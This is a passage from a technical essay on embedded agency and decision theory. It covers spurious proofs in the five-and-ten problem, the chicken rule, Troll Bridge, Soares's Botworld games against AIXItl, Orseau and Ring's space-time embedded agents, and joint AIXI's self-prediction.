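7. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P.
8. The agent finds this proof and takes the five.

Everything the agent proves is true. The statements "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10" and "if the agent takes the ten, it gets a million" are also true. The agent's mistake is to compare its options using such statements. More computing power does not help, and a search too short to reach the proof would leave the agent with the ten.

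Demski and Garrabrant concede that the agent's code favours this outcome, because the agent takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten only by default. A more even-handed agent could accept any proof about what both bills pay and take whichever bill the proof shows to pay more. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, since it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But if a designer replaces the payment rule with an equivalent, much more complicated program, the sensible proof gets longer while the spurious proof hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

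People, too, can have absurd beliefs about acts they won't take. Someone who is sure of taking the ten might think "I'd have to be blind to take the five". That belief is harmless because it counts against the worse option, whereas the agent's counts against the better one. By acting on its belief, the agent makes it true in the empty sense of step 4.

### Acting against one's own proofs

One repair is the "chicken rule". Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some act, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that act.

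Suppose again that P is provable. Under P the ten pays 0, but under the payment rule it pays 10, so the two together prove that the agent does not take the ten. By the chicken rule, the agent then takes it and gets 10 dollars, so P is false. Because a proof of P would now make P false instead of true, Löb's theorem no longer applies. If the axioms are consistent, P has no proof.

The drawback is that the agent behaves like the contrary device in a diagonal problem whenever its own axioms settle what it will do. If those axioms are consistent, the agent can never prove its choice in advance, however simple its code is. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the broader claim that a free agent may sometimes be unpredictable even to someone with full information about it. The chicken rule has a narrower effect, because an outside observer who assumes that the agent's axioms are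 consistent can often prove what it will do.

A test that requires the agent to prove what it will do next would therefore fail this agent because of a safeguard in its design. The copy game is a better test because the agent can prove that the two moves match without proving which move it will make.

### Conditioning on acts the agent will not take

An agent that works with probabilities can run into the same difficulty as a division by zero. The usual definition of the probability of an outcome given an act is

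$$P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{act})=\frac{P(\text{outcome and act})}{P(\text{act})}$$

If the agent is certain it won't take the ten, both the numerator and the denominator are 0. An idealised Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so it would know its own act as soon as it knew its own code.

Hájek would prefer to treat conditional probabilities as basic rather than define them by this ratio. Rabinowicz likewise suggests that an agent can have a probability for an outcome given an act even when the act has probability zero or no probability at all. He requires the conditional probability to equal the ratio only when the act's probability is positive.

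This removes the division by zero, but the remaining requirement does not determine what the agent should believe about an act of probability zero. The agent can meet it while being certain that taking the ten would yield 10, or while being certain that it would yield 0. The designer still has to get sensible values from somewhere else.

Giving every act a small positive probability does not guarantee sensible values either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10 to a working agent, but a damaged agent on the right path would lose 100. Since the agent expects to go right only when damaged, it values going right at −100. It therefore keeps going left and never learns that the right path is better. Uncertainty about which problem the agent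 faces may not help. If the agent is 95% sure that it faces a five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still work in that case.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have the agent condition on statements in its own internal language that mean roughly "I do $a$". If the agent does not yet know the details of its own policy, such a statement is neither a contradiction nor a tautology, so the agent can consider each act in turn. This suits a bounded agent that has not finished its calculation, but it also requires the agent to stay partly ignorant of its choice until it has compared the options.

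### Learning from random acts

An agent can learn sensible values for its acts from experience when logic does not supply them. In epsilon-exploration, the agent acts at random with a small probability, epsilon. If it explores in 1% of rounds by tossing a coin between the bills, it will sometimes take the ten and see that it pays $10. Once it has learned to prefer the ten, further exploration costs it an average of 2.5 cents per round, because it still takes the five in 0.5% of rounds.

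The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration rounds as a special case and ignore what it learned from them in ordinary rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a chicken rule with a threshold above zero, under which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one.

A more serious problem arises when an act has different results as a rare accident than as a regular habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a theft that happens only through random exploration, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable. If it then makes stealing its normal policy, the interviewer will see this in the code and not hire it. Independent exploration misleads copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma for a similar reason.

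### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem shows that the chicken rule and exploration can themselves lead to bad reasoning. In the forum post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, an agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing normally has a payoff of 10, and staying has a payoff of 0. In the purely logical version, crossing has a payoff of −10 if Peano arithmetic, which the agent uses for its proofs, is inconsistent. The agent tries to prove each act's payoff and takes the act with the highest proven payoff. According to the post, this design avoids the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem.

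Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that C is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. Given its code, the agent must have found a proof that crossing pays 10, or possibly 0 if it breaks ties in favour of crossing.
3. The axioms now prove two different payoffs for crossing, so they prove that the agent does not cross. But it crosses because it found a proof, and the axioms can verify this too. They therefore prove both that it crosses and that it doesn't, so they are inconsistent.
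4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. Therefore, if C is provable, C is true.
6. The axioms can prove step 5, so by Löb's theorem they prove C.
7. They also prove that staying pays 0. The agent stays.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's refusal to take the ten makes the claim about the ten true, because it makes the claim's antecedent false. Steps 1 to 5 here assume that the agent crosses and infer that something must be wrong with its logic, without using a false antecedent in that way. The agent treats crossing as evidence of a hidden defect, much as an agent following the evidential rule treats petting a kitten as evidence of a parasite.

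The agent's refusal to cross is understandable in this version, because it acts only on proof and cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. But that should leave it unsure about the bridge, and instead it is certain that crossing would destroy it. A commenter defends the reasoning by arguing that the agent would have to prove its own consistency to cross, which only an inconsistent system can do. A reply compares this reasoning to that of a chess player who rejects a move because only a mad player would make it, without first working out where it leads, and so may miss a good move.

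The agent makes a plainer mistake in the probabilistic version. It now maximises expected utility and is certain of everything it can prove. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if its probability of crossing is 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent proved C, it would expect −10 from crossing, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. A proof of C would therefore again make C true, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove C.

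The agent stays no matter how small the damage is. Suppose the loss from the explosion is 0.000001 instead of 10. An agent that weighed the risks would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. This agent gives up a likely gain of 10 because it has proved that the small loss is certain.

Exploration doesn't solve the problem, because crossing at random also counts as crossing for a dumb reason, so the troll can punish it. According to the post, which doesn't give the proof, a logical inductor that explores may cross safely for a long time, receiving 10 each time, before it finds the Löb argument and stops crossing. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which does not reason about proofs, can keep crossing if its initial estimate of the reward for crossing is high enough.

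The troll is arguably unfair in the probabilistic version, because it checks which part of the agent's code led it to cross. The logical version is harder to dismiss as unfair, because its payoffs depend only on the act and on a fixed fact about arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, a program that always crosses gets 10.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and use it to study when agents can trust later versions of themselves. This observation doesn't help the agent at the bridge, because that agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. A designer could weaken this link between proof and belief enough to block the argument, but improving the agent's logical knowledge might then make its decisions worse.

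Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which *Troll Bridge* describes as much more common than problems with trolls. The post suggests that a real solution may need a full account of logical counterfactuals, meaning what would follow from an act the agent can prove it will not take.

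## Testing agents whose own code and heat affect the outcome

In the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge, the troll checks which part of the agent's code made it cross. Other environments could also respond to an agent's code, or to side effects of running it, such as heat. In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, described two games of this kind and argued that AIXItl does badly in both, however large it is. AIXItl's definition assumes that it affects the world only through its output channel, which stops being true once someone builds it inside the world.

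### The Precommitment game

Soares set the first game in Botworld, a simulated world that he wrote with Benja Fallenstein and that MIRI (2014) released that April. MIRI described it as a cellular automaton (a grid whose cells all change by fixed rules) for studying agents that modify themselves. Botworld's robots move between cells and lift and drop items. Each robot runs on a small computer with numbered memory registers that other robots can read. According to *Exploring Botworld*, the aim was to create concrete versions of cases that existing theories of agents handle clumsily, such as one in which someone else reads an agent's source code.

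The Precommitment game has two cells and two robots, Rob and Omega, and lasts five steps. Rob starts in the left cell, its home, with cargo worth $1. Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100 and shields that Rob can't break in time. The player who programs Rob scores the total value of the items that robots in the left cell hold at the end. Omega will trade cargo with Rob only if it can verify beforehand that Rob will hand over the $1 cargo.

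Omega can't verify this by simulating Rob, because Rob's computer may be large enough to run an AIXItl. Instead, Omega reads Rob's first eight registers and accepts only one arrangement. Registers 0, 1 and 2 are for the running program, the input and the output. The other five must hold the following.

| Register | Required content |
|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing |
| 4 | The command to drop the cargo |
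| 5 | A loop that waits for the next step, then runs register 6 |
| 6 | Instructions to copy register 4 into the output register, then run register 7 |
| 7 | Another waiting loop, after which Rob may run anything |

A robot arranged like this will certainly drop its cargo on the next step. Omega's check rejects many robots that would have traded honestly, but it never accepts one that would cheat.

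1. Move to the right cell.
2. Keep its registers in the required arrangement while Omega inspects them.
3. Drop the $1 cargo, while Omega drops the $100 cargo.
4. Lift the $100 cargo.
5. Move back to the left cell.

Botworld's code includes a short program that does this and scores $100. A robot that never leaves home scores $1.

### Why AIXItl cannot win at any size

No one expects a learning agent to win a game like this on its first try, so Soares has Rob play it repeatedly and keeps the contents of Rob's registers between games. He uses Rob's input and output registers as AIXItl's input and output channels, and rewards AIXItl according to the value of any cargo in the left cell when the game ends.

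AIXItl then chooses only what goes into the output register. Its own program occupies other registers and runs again on every step, whatever command it issues. Omega requires Rob to spend a step running a waiting loop instead of AIXItl. No sequence of commands can make this happen, so AIXItl never gets the $100, even by accident. Training can only change which commands it issues, and raising $l$ or $t$ only makes its program larger. Soares adds that the uncomputable AIXI would fail the same way in a universe that could run it.

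This is a deduction from AIXItl's definition rather than an experimental result, because no existing computer could run AIXItl. In an earlier sketch of the game, the other robot hands over its cargo only if its visitor has become the smallest program that never acts. An AIXI that decides to do nothing forever behaves like that program but has different code, so the robot keeps its cargo.

### The HeatingUp game

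Soares's second game is meant to be more realistic because nobody in it reads anyone's code. Rob chooses whether to cooperate or exploit, and Omega chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Rob's payoff comes first.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rob can exploit Omega only after a long calculation, which heats Rob's hardware. Suppose Omega has a thermometer and defects exactly when Rob heats up. Rob should then cooperate without thinking much, which earns a payoff of 2.

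AIXItl runs its full search on every turn, even an easy one, so it heats up every time and gets a payoff of 1. After enough rounds it could predict that payoff with near certainty, and one of the programs inside it might even contain a correct theory of the thermometer. But its only outputs are "cooperate" and "exploit", neither of which stops the search, and a larger AIXItl would only produce more heat.

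A reader suggested that Rob could stay hot on purpose by doing heavy calculations in every round, so that Omega can't infer its move from its temperature. If Rob then exploits Omega in a fraction $e$ of rounds, Omega averages $2(1-e)$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Omega should therefore cooperate as long as $e$ is below one half, and Rob averages $2+e$. At $e=0.4$, Rob gets 2.4 and Omega gets 1.2. Another commenter replied that the game assumes an Omega that transparently follows its thermometer rule, and against that Omega, Rob earns only 1 by staying hot. But AIXItl's constant heat would not necessarily hurt it against an Omega that judged it by its past moves.

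### Giving AIXItl access to its own code

One commenter proposed a way for AIXItl to win the Precommitment game. AIXItl runs on a virtual machine inside Rob. Its input is the current state of Rob's registers, and its output is a complete new program for Rob. The virtual machine saves a backup of everything, including AIXItl, and then hands control to the new program. Each program must be written in a language that guarantees it will finish, and its last instruction reloads the backup.

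AIXItl treats Rob as a separate robot to which it sends programs, without representing the fact that Rob also contains AIXItl. This arrangement still seems able to win. Omega places no conditions on registers beyond the first eight, so the backup can go there, and the program that runs after the waiting loop can fetch the cargo, go home and reload AIXItl. A bad program loses only one game, so AIXItl can learn by trial and error. The same arrangement might help with HeatingUp, because AIXItl is only stored data and gives off no heat while a short program plays. It would still have to finish its search before Omega reads the thermometer.

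The commenter admits that this leaves other problems. AIXItl still doesn't understand that it can die, and it has no control over the backup, so an Omega that required the backup's register to be empty would defeat it. The suggested remedy is to let AIXItl choose where the backup goes, with an automatic check that each program will restore it.

Soares granted that someone could probably make such a variant useful, but he thought it was a backwards way to study self-modification when a toy model could address it directly. That may be good advice for researchers, but by granting that a variant could be useful, Soares also conceded that the failure depends on how the designer connects AIXItl to the robot.

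The other obvious repair is to connect AIXItl's output channel directly to its program registers, with no backup. Soares objects that the result stops being AIXItl after the first step. Hutter's proofs about AIXItl don't apply to the program it writes next, which may not even have a model of its environment. A commenter expected the agent to overwrite itself almost immediately with something useless, since it starts out knowing nothing about self-modification. This seems likely, because an agent can't learn from a mistake that erases its ability to learn, and AIXI's formula assumes that the same maximising agent will choose every later action, even after the rewrite.

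### What the winning program's designer knew

The same commenter argued instead that the short program succeeded because its designer knew the rules. If Omega had demanded a different arrangement of registers, the program would have failed too. Soares himself calls the program a hard-coded strategy and "hardly a rational agent".

Despite the objection, the program still supports two of Soares's claims. Its success proves that the game has a solution, so this is not another diagonal problem. It also refutes the loose version of AIXItl's guarantee, though not Hutter's theorem. But the program can't show that a general agent would win by understanding its own position. That would require a program that starts without knowing the rules, reads Omega's code, and rearranges its own registers to match. Soares thinks an ideal agent should manage this after enough games, but he doesn't provide one.

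Losing to a specialised program may also mean little in a world that can read source code. Orseau and Ring (2012) observe in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that, for every agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all other agents a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well as every other agent in all such environments, even in the long run. The Precommitment game is less arbitrary, because Omega would accept any program in the right arrangement and has a reason for its demand. It still fails the minimal standard of fairness used for the copy game, which requires the payoff to depend only on what the players do. Soares admits that the game may seem somewhat unfair. HeatingUp has a milder form of the same problem, because heat is a physical effect of how an agent decides.

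### What Solomonoff induction can learn about its own machine

Some readers thought that Soares and his colleagues underestimated AIXI. One commenter made much the same argument as Xia in *The Problem with AIXI*, but with a camera and a mirror instead of the scanner. The commenter argued that an AIXI that sees its robot in the mirror will learn to predict its percepts by simulating a similar robot. Its simulation of its own computer can never be exact, but it can be arbitrarily accurate.

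The commenter then found the limit while describing such a simulation in detail. Each hypothesis takes AIXI's action as an input. The simulated robot may receive light through its camera and process it correctly, but its motor receives whatever action AIXI is considering, not the result of that processing. If a laser cut the simulated computer in half, the motor would still receive AIXI's chosen action. (The commenter later became less sure that this was the right reading of Hutter's formula.) Soares concludes that AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory match its own reasoning and still not pay a penny to protect that memory from a cosmic ray.

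A different reader pointed out that AIXI's mixture also contains worlds in which its actions stop having any effect after a certain turn and a "successor" controls the robot from then on. In such a world, AIXI has a reason to care what the successor is like. But these hypotheses need enough weight to affect AIXI's choices before the first modification, when no percept has yet favoured them. If describing the successor and the moment of the switch takes 40 extra bits, the hypothesis starts with about a trillionth of the weight of the same world without a switch. Both predict identical percepts until the switch happens, so the ratio stays the same until it is too late to help.

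So the readers were right that AIXI can learn a great deal about the hardware it runs on, and Soares said he had never denied it. Orseau and Ring, however, write that neither AIXI nor AIXItl can predict changes to its own code "even in principle". The successor worlds suggest a weaker conclusion, at least for AIXI, which can represent something close to such a change but would give it very little weight until the change had already happened.

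### Prediction or control

Even a perfect self-model would not help AIXItl in Soares's original set-up. If it knew exactly what it would do, what Omega was looking for and how hot its processor would get, it could still write only to the output register, so it would get $1 in the first game and 1 point in the second. On the virtual machine, AIXItl has no self-model but can replace the robot's program, and it seems able to win. Both games therefore test whether an agent controls its own code and computation, not whether it can predict its own choice.

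AIXItl fails the Precommitment game because it lacks an output it needs, but the four comparisons for telling a shortage of computing power from a missing self-model would wrongly suggest a missing self-model. AIXItl fails at every budget, even if someone explains Omega's rule to it, while a much smaller program succeeds. A tester can detect the missing output by adding it and changing nothing else. In HeatingUp, for example, the agent could get a third command that switches its processor off for one turn and cooperates by default. AIXItl might learn to use this command just because a reward of 2 tends to follow it, much as it might learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

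One commenter similarly argued that any robot running AIXItl needs a component that translates AIXItl's output bits into physical actions, and that if this component can't produce the action "move right", no program can make the robot go right. He pointed out that Soares's argument doesn't refer to what AIXItl computes. He also doubted that people would do any better, since nobody can use willpower to reprogram their brain or stop it giving off heat. Another reader answered that people can sit in an ice bath or take a sedative. But those are ordinary physical actions, so the example supports the view that AIXItl's problem is the lack of a suitable action.

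Soares replied that it doesn't matter whether humans could win, because an ideal agent should. His games show that AIXItl's definition omits something that physical agents need, but they are weaker evidence about its reasoning. When Wyeth announced his paper with Hutter in 2025, he wrote that he had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent. He hadn't found one, so he and Hutter investigated the question themselves.

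Self-prediction becomes relevant once an agent can rewrite itself. To choose a good successor, the agent must predict what that successor will do. It must also know that its own thinking produces heat if it is to decide to stop thinking for that reason. A game would test this only if every contestant could rewrite its own code and stop its own thinking.

### Scoring agents that are part of the world

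Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the usual measure for ranking agents across many environments. It adds up an agent's expected total reward in every environment, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score, almost by definition. But the measure can't represent a game like HeatingUp, because it includes no way for an agent's heat to affect the environment.

Soares took up the problem in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015). He distinguishes a problem of induction, in which an agent has to infer from its senses what universe contains and computes it, from a problem of interaction, in which the agent has to achieve complex goals in that universe. Under So8res's forum post of the same title (2015) (So8res is Soares's username), a reader called benjyhirsch suggested giving the computer heat sensors, so that its temperature becomes part of its observations.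 Soares replied that an agent with a high Legg–Hutter score might then succeed, but that AIXItl almost certainly would not, as it can't consider limiting its computation for a few turns. He was more interested in finding a score that covers such games at all. This would need a set of universes and a rule for placing an agent inside each of them. Schematically,

$$\text{score}(A)=\sum_e w(e)\,u(\text{history of universe }e\text{ with agent }A\text{ running inside it})$$

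where $w(e)$ is the weight of universe $e$ and $u$ the value of what happens in it.

The placement rule in this formula can decide the result, since AIXItl loses the Precommitment game when it writes to the output register but may win it on a virtual machine. The value $u$ should depend on what actually happens and not only on what the agent observes, or an agent could score well by tampering with its own sensors. Soares gives the example of an agent meant to produce as much diamond as possible. Scoring it from its observations alone would require a method for working out how much diamond actually exists, and he thinks such a method would already be most of a general AI. In the comments, he said that a formal set of universes and a placement rule would be progress, but he did not claim to have achieved this.

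Orseau and Ring had already proposed a more radical definition. They reach it in two stages. A *space-embedded* agent keeps its code and memory in the environment. At each step it proposes its own next program, and the environment decides what that program will actually be, but a separate and infinitely powerful device still does the agent's computing. For a *space-time-embedded* agent, the environment does the computing as well. The agent is then a string of bits on a tape that the world reads and writes like any other part of its memory. The best agent is

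$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the initial content of the agent's tape, limited to $\tilde l$ bits, and $\pi_t$ is the content at step $t$. The distribution $\rho$ is the designer's best estimate of how the world works, $u$ is the value of the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$.

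This formula has a single $\max$, over the agent's initial bits, whereas AIXI's has one for every future turn. $\rho$ predicts everything the agent does afterwards, so the formula allows for the agent losing its code or choosing badly later. Heat, inspection by other agents and accidental damage all enter through $\rho$. Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. The agent starts as a square of cells and scores a point for every step that a particular pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial square might have to detect and avoid them.

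The definition also deals with the objection about what the designer knew. If $\rho$ assigns probability 1 to the rules of the Precommitment game, the short fixed program is among the best agents, and it gets full marks without understanding anything. Suppose instead that $\rho$ assigns equal probability to 100 versions of Omega, each requiring a different arrangement of registers. A fixed program gets $100 from one of them and at most $1 from each of the others, so it averages less than $2. Over repeated games, a program that could read Omega's code and adapt would average far more.

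Orseau and Ring rank the possible initial programs by their value, with no special treatment for self-reference, so the best program reasons about itself only if that helps. This makes the ranking an attractive criterion for judging agents, but it doesn't provide a way to build a self-model or find the best program. Orseau and Ring concede that the definition makes an agent's actions harder to reason about, and that we know too little about $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in.

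Wyeth and Hutter agree that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. Their doubt seems justified if the goal is to prove theorems about learning. AIXI's guarantees rely on a fixed agent that keeps its beliefs and updates them on a record of its percepts. A string of bits that the world may overwrite at any moment has no such stability, beliefs or record by default. The definition is more useful for specifying what it would mean to win games like Soares's, where the usual measure gives no answer.

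## Letting a universal agent predict its own actions

AIXI assigns no probability to its own actions. The most direct fix is to let its mixture predict actions as well as percepts, as if one world produced both. An agent with such a mixture could learn that its actions match those of its copy. It might also find a theory of physics that accounts for everything it does, and conclude that its choices change nothing.

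### Existential despair

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this danger in the forum post *AIXI and Existential Despair*. In his example, an approximate version of AIXI runs on a computer in an indestructible box, with an input wire for its percepts and an output wire for its actions. The universe follows simple laws that the agent can infer. Two hypotheses then predict every percept correctly.

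- In the *control model*, the agent's outputs set the voltage on the output wire, and physics governs everything else.
- In the *physics model*, physics governs everything, including the computer in the box. This hypothesis ignores the agent's outputs.

The physics model works because a simulation of the universe includes the box, so it recomputes whatever the agent sends down the wire. It is also shorter than the control model because it doesn't have to specify which voltages the outputs control, and when. Christiano estimates the difference at about 10,000 bits, which gives the physics model $2^{10{,}000}$ times the weight of the control model.

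Under the physics model, every action leads to the same reward, so this model can't affect which action scores highest. One commenter asked why its probability should matter, since the agent would act on the remaining hypotheses. Christiano answered that many of these hypotheses are only slightly longer than the physics model. One of them matches the physics model except that a certain string of 19 output bits earns a large reward. If this exception takes 100 bits to describe, the hypothesis still has $2^{9{,}900}$ times the weight of the control model. The agent would try the string, get no reward, and go on to the next one. Christiano expects the agent's behaviour to be almost entirely arbitrary.

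Another reader objected that for every hypothesis in which a string adds reward, there is one in which it subtracts the same amount, so the two cancel. This is exactly true only if the programs for the two hypotheses have the same length. If the subtracting program is one bit longer, half the weight of the adding program remains, which is still $2^{9{,}899}$ times the weight of the control model. Christiano thinks it "outlandishly unlikely" that all such hypotheses cancel.

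A more serious objection is that AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as input, so they don't have to predict them. The commenter who raised it thought the argument mainly applies to agents whose mixture predicts actions too. How much receiving the actions helps a hypothesis depends on the world. If a repeater sends each output straight back as the next percept, a program that copies its input may be far shorter than one that recomputes the agent's complicated outputs. In Christiano's universe, however, simple laws already produce the agent, so the physics model needs no extra bits to describe it.

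### Why an approximate agent might escape

The agent can't run the physics model in full, because it would have to simulate itself. It can check only a few bits on the output wire against that model, but it can check almost every bit against the control model, which predicts that the wire carries the agent's own output. If the agent assigns each unchecked bit a probability of one half, the physics model loses half its weight for every such bit.

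Suppose the wire has carried 20,000 bits. The agent has checked 19,900 of them against the control model and 5,000 against the physics model. The control model is penalised by 100 bits and the physics model by 15,000, which more than cancels the physics model's 10,000-bit lead. The agent then believes that it controls the wire, and acts sensibly.

Christiano doubts that this would last. A reasonable agent would give some fixed probability to the claim that the physics model gets every bit right. Even a probability of 1% gives the model a penalty of only about 7 bits, however many bits remain unchecked. An agent that could watch its own hardware would also see the causes of its outputs, and the control model would lose most of its advantage. The inference software might even use the fact that an algorithm produces the outputs. Knowing more could make the agent do worse, as in Drescher's variant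 of Newcomb's problem.

One commenter described a hypothesis that would avoid the despair. Given a possible output, it computes the percept that would follow if the agent's program returned that output. It predicts correctly while taking the agent's outputs into account, and in the copy game it would connect the two moves correctly. Christiano agreed that training might make an agent behave as if it held this hypothesis, but doubted that the agent could come to believe it.

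### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

Exact AIXI has a different problem because it is uncomputable. No program can recompute its outputs, so no physics model in its mixture can either. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how far AIXI is from being computable.

| Level | What a computer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Calculate the value to any required accuracy | A program that always prints the same percept |
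| Lower semicomputable | Keep raising an estimate towards the value, without knowing how far it has to go | AIXI's hypotheses and their mixture |
| Limit computable | Produce estimates that may rise or fall but eventually approach the value | A version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best |
| Beyond limit computable | None of these | AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter originally defined it |

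Ties are one source of the difficulty. If two actions have exactly equal values, the agent can choose either, but no computer can always recognise a tie, because the next improvement in its estimates might show that the values differ. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best doesn't need to know whether there is a tie. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because researchers could not approximate it otherwise.

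With a finite horizon, AIXI may be lower in the table, but it is still uncomputable, which is enough to exclude it from its own hypothesis class. If a lower semicomputable hypothesis predicted AIXI's actions, it would give probability 1 to the right action and 0 to the others. A computer could then raise its estimates of these probabilities until one passed one half, and output that action, so AIXI would be computable. But Leike and Hutter proved that, on a suitable universal machine, computing AIXI's choices is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no computer can do.

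If AIXI used a mixture of lower semicomputable hypotheses to predict itself, the mixture would therefore have no grain of truth. The usual convergence theorem would then not show that the mixture learns to predict AIXI's actions, or even the percepts that follow them.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless studied what happens if a universal agent applies Solomonoff induction to the whole history of actions and percepts. They call this agent joint AIXI. Let $h$ be the history so far, $\nu_i$ a hypothesis about the whole sequence, and $w_i$ its prior weight. When joint AIXI considers action $a_t$, it predicts the next percept by

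$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid h a_t),\qquad w_i(h a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h a_t)}{\xi_U(h a_t)}$$

The agent then plans as AIXI does, except that the weights on its hypotheses now also depend on $a_t$. Even before any percept arrives, a hypothesis gains weight if it assigned high probability to the action being considered.

Suppose that in the copy game joint AIXI has only two hypotheses, with equal weight. In the first, both machines run a program that tends to cooperate, so the agent cooperates with probability 90% and the other machine certainly cooperates. In the second, both run a program that tends to defect, so the agent cooperates with probability 10% and the other machine certainly defects.

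| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Weight if the agent cooperates | Weight if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative program | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Defecting program | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Cooperating is worth $0.9\times3+0.1\times0=2.7$, and defecting is worth $0.1\times5+0.9\times1=1.4$, so joint AIXI cooperates. AIXI leaves both weights at 0.5, which makes cooperating worth 1.5 and defecting worth 3.

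So joint AIXI is an evidential agent and would leave the kitten alone in the parasite example. The full mixture also contains hypotheses that don't connect the two machines, so whether joint AIXI cooperates on the first move depends on its prior.

When joint AIXI considers an act that it almost never takes, it relies on the hypotheses that made the act likely. These hypotheses may be strange, as they were for the agent that expected to go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it.

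### Evidence from one action or from a whole policy

Over several turns, an evidential agent can count more than its next action as evidence. Everitt and colleagues define two sequential versions of evidential decision theory and one of causal decision theory. The three differ in the probability they give to the hidden state $s$ when they predict the next percept:

$$\text{action-evidential: }P(s\mid h,a_t)\qquad\text{policy-evidential: }P(s\mid h,\pi_{t:m})\qquad\text{causal: }P(s\mid h)$$

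$\pi_{t:m}$ stands for everything the agent's policy would do from now until the last turn $m$, including its responses to percepts it may never receive. All three rules count *past* actions as evidence. Everitt and colleagues proved that a causal agent would gain nothing from considering its whole policy, because it never treats an intended action as evidence.

They programmed the three rules and ran them on variants of Newcomb's problem and the parasite problem.

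| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| With a contract | Don't sign, one box | Don't sign, one box | Sign, one box |
| With a chance to look | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Kitten and doctor | See doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | See doctor, pet |

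The contract costs 300,000 dollars and obliges the agent to pay 2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because the penalty makes taking one box better by 1,000 dollars and the predictor foresees this. It ends up with 700,000 dollars, while the evidential agents get the full million. But the evidential agents refuse a free look into the opaque box, since they would take both boxes once they had seen its contents.

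The two evidential rules lead to different choices when the agent can pay a doctor to test it for the parasite before it knows whether it will meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent reflects that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the test. The action-evidential agent doesn't draw this conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. Everitt and colleagues judge the rules by the utility their agents receive, and conclude that neither evidential nor causal decision theory is the final answer.

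Wyeth and Hutter classify joint AIXI as a kind of action-evidential agent and call it somewhat short-sighted, because its predictions ignore the actions it intends to take later. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses the action-evidential rule for its embedded Bayesian agents. The rule suits agents that learn from raw sequences, because it needs only the probabilities of actions and percepts. The causal rule's recommendation can depend on whether a modeller assigns some of the uncertainty to the hidden state or to chance, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for choosing between them.

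### When the mixture fails to learn that a percept copies an action

Because joint AIXI has no grain of truth, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks its actions. In their environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and always receives the same bit back as its percept. Repeated play against an exact copy of the agent has this form.

They adapt results about prediction from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011). By their Theorem 6, there is a sequence in which every percept copies the preceding action, yet the mixture's probability for the correct percept keeps dropping below some fixed level below 1, so it does not converge to 1. By Theorem 7, there is a sequence of actions for which the probability of all the correct percepts so far, given those actions, tends to 0. For example, if the probability of the correct percept drops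 to 0.9 a hundred times, the product of the probabilities is already below 0.00003.

AIXI's own mixture can't fail in this way because it contains the copying environment with some fixed weight, so the probability it gives to the correct percepts always stays above a positive constant. It follows that the joint mixture does not dominate AIXI's mixture (Theorem 8). That is, there is no positive constant $c$ such that the joint mixture always gives percepts at least $c$ times the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them.

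The missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence has ended. Some programs print the history so far and then nothing more, and an adversary can steer the history towards them:

1. Choose a number $n$ and start with an empty string.
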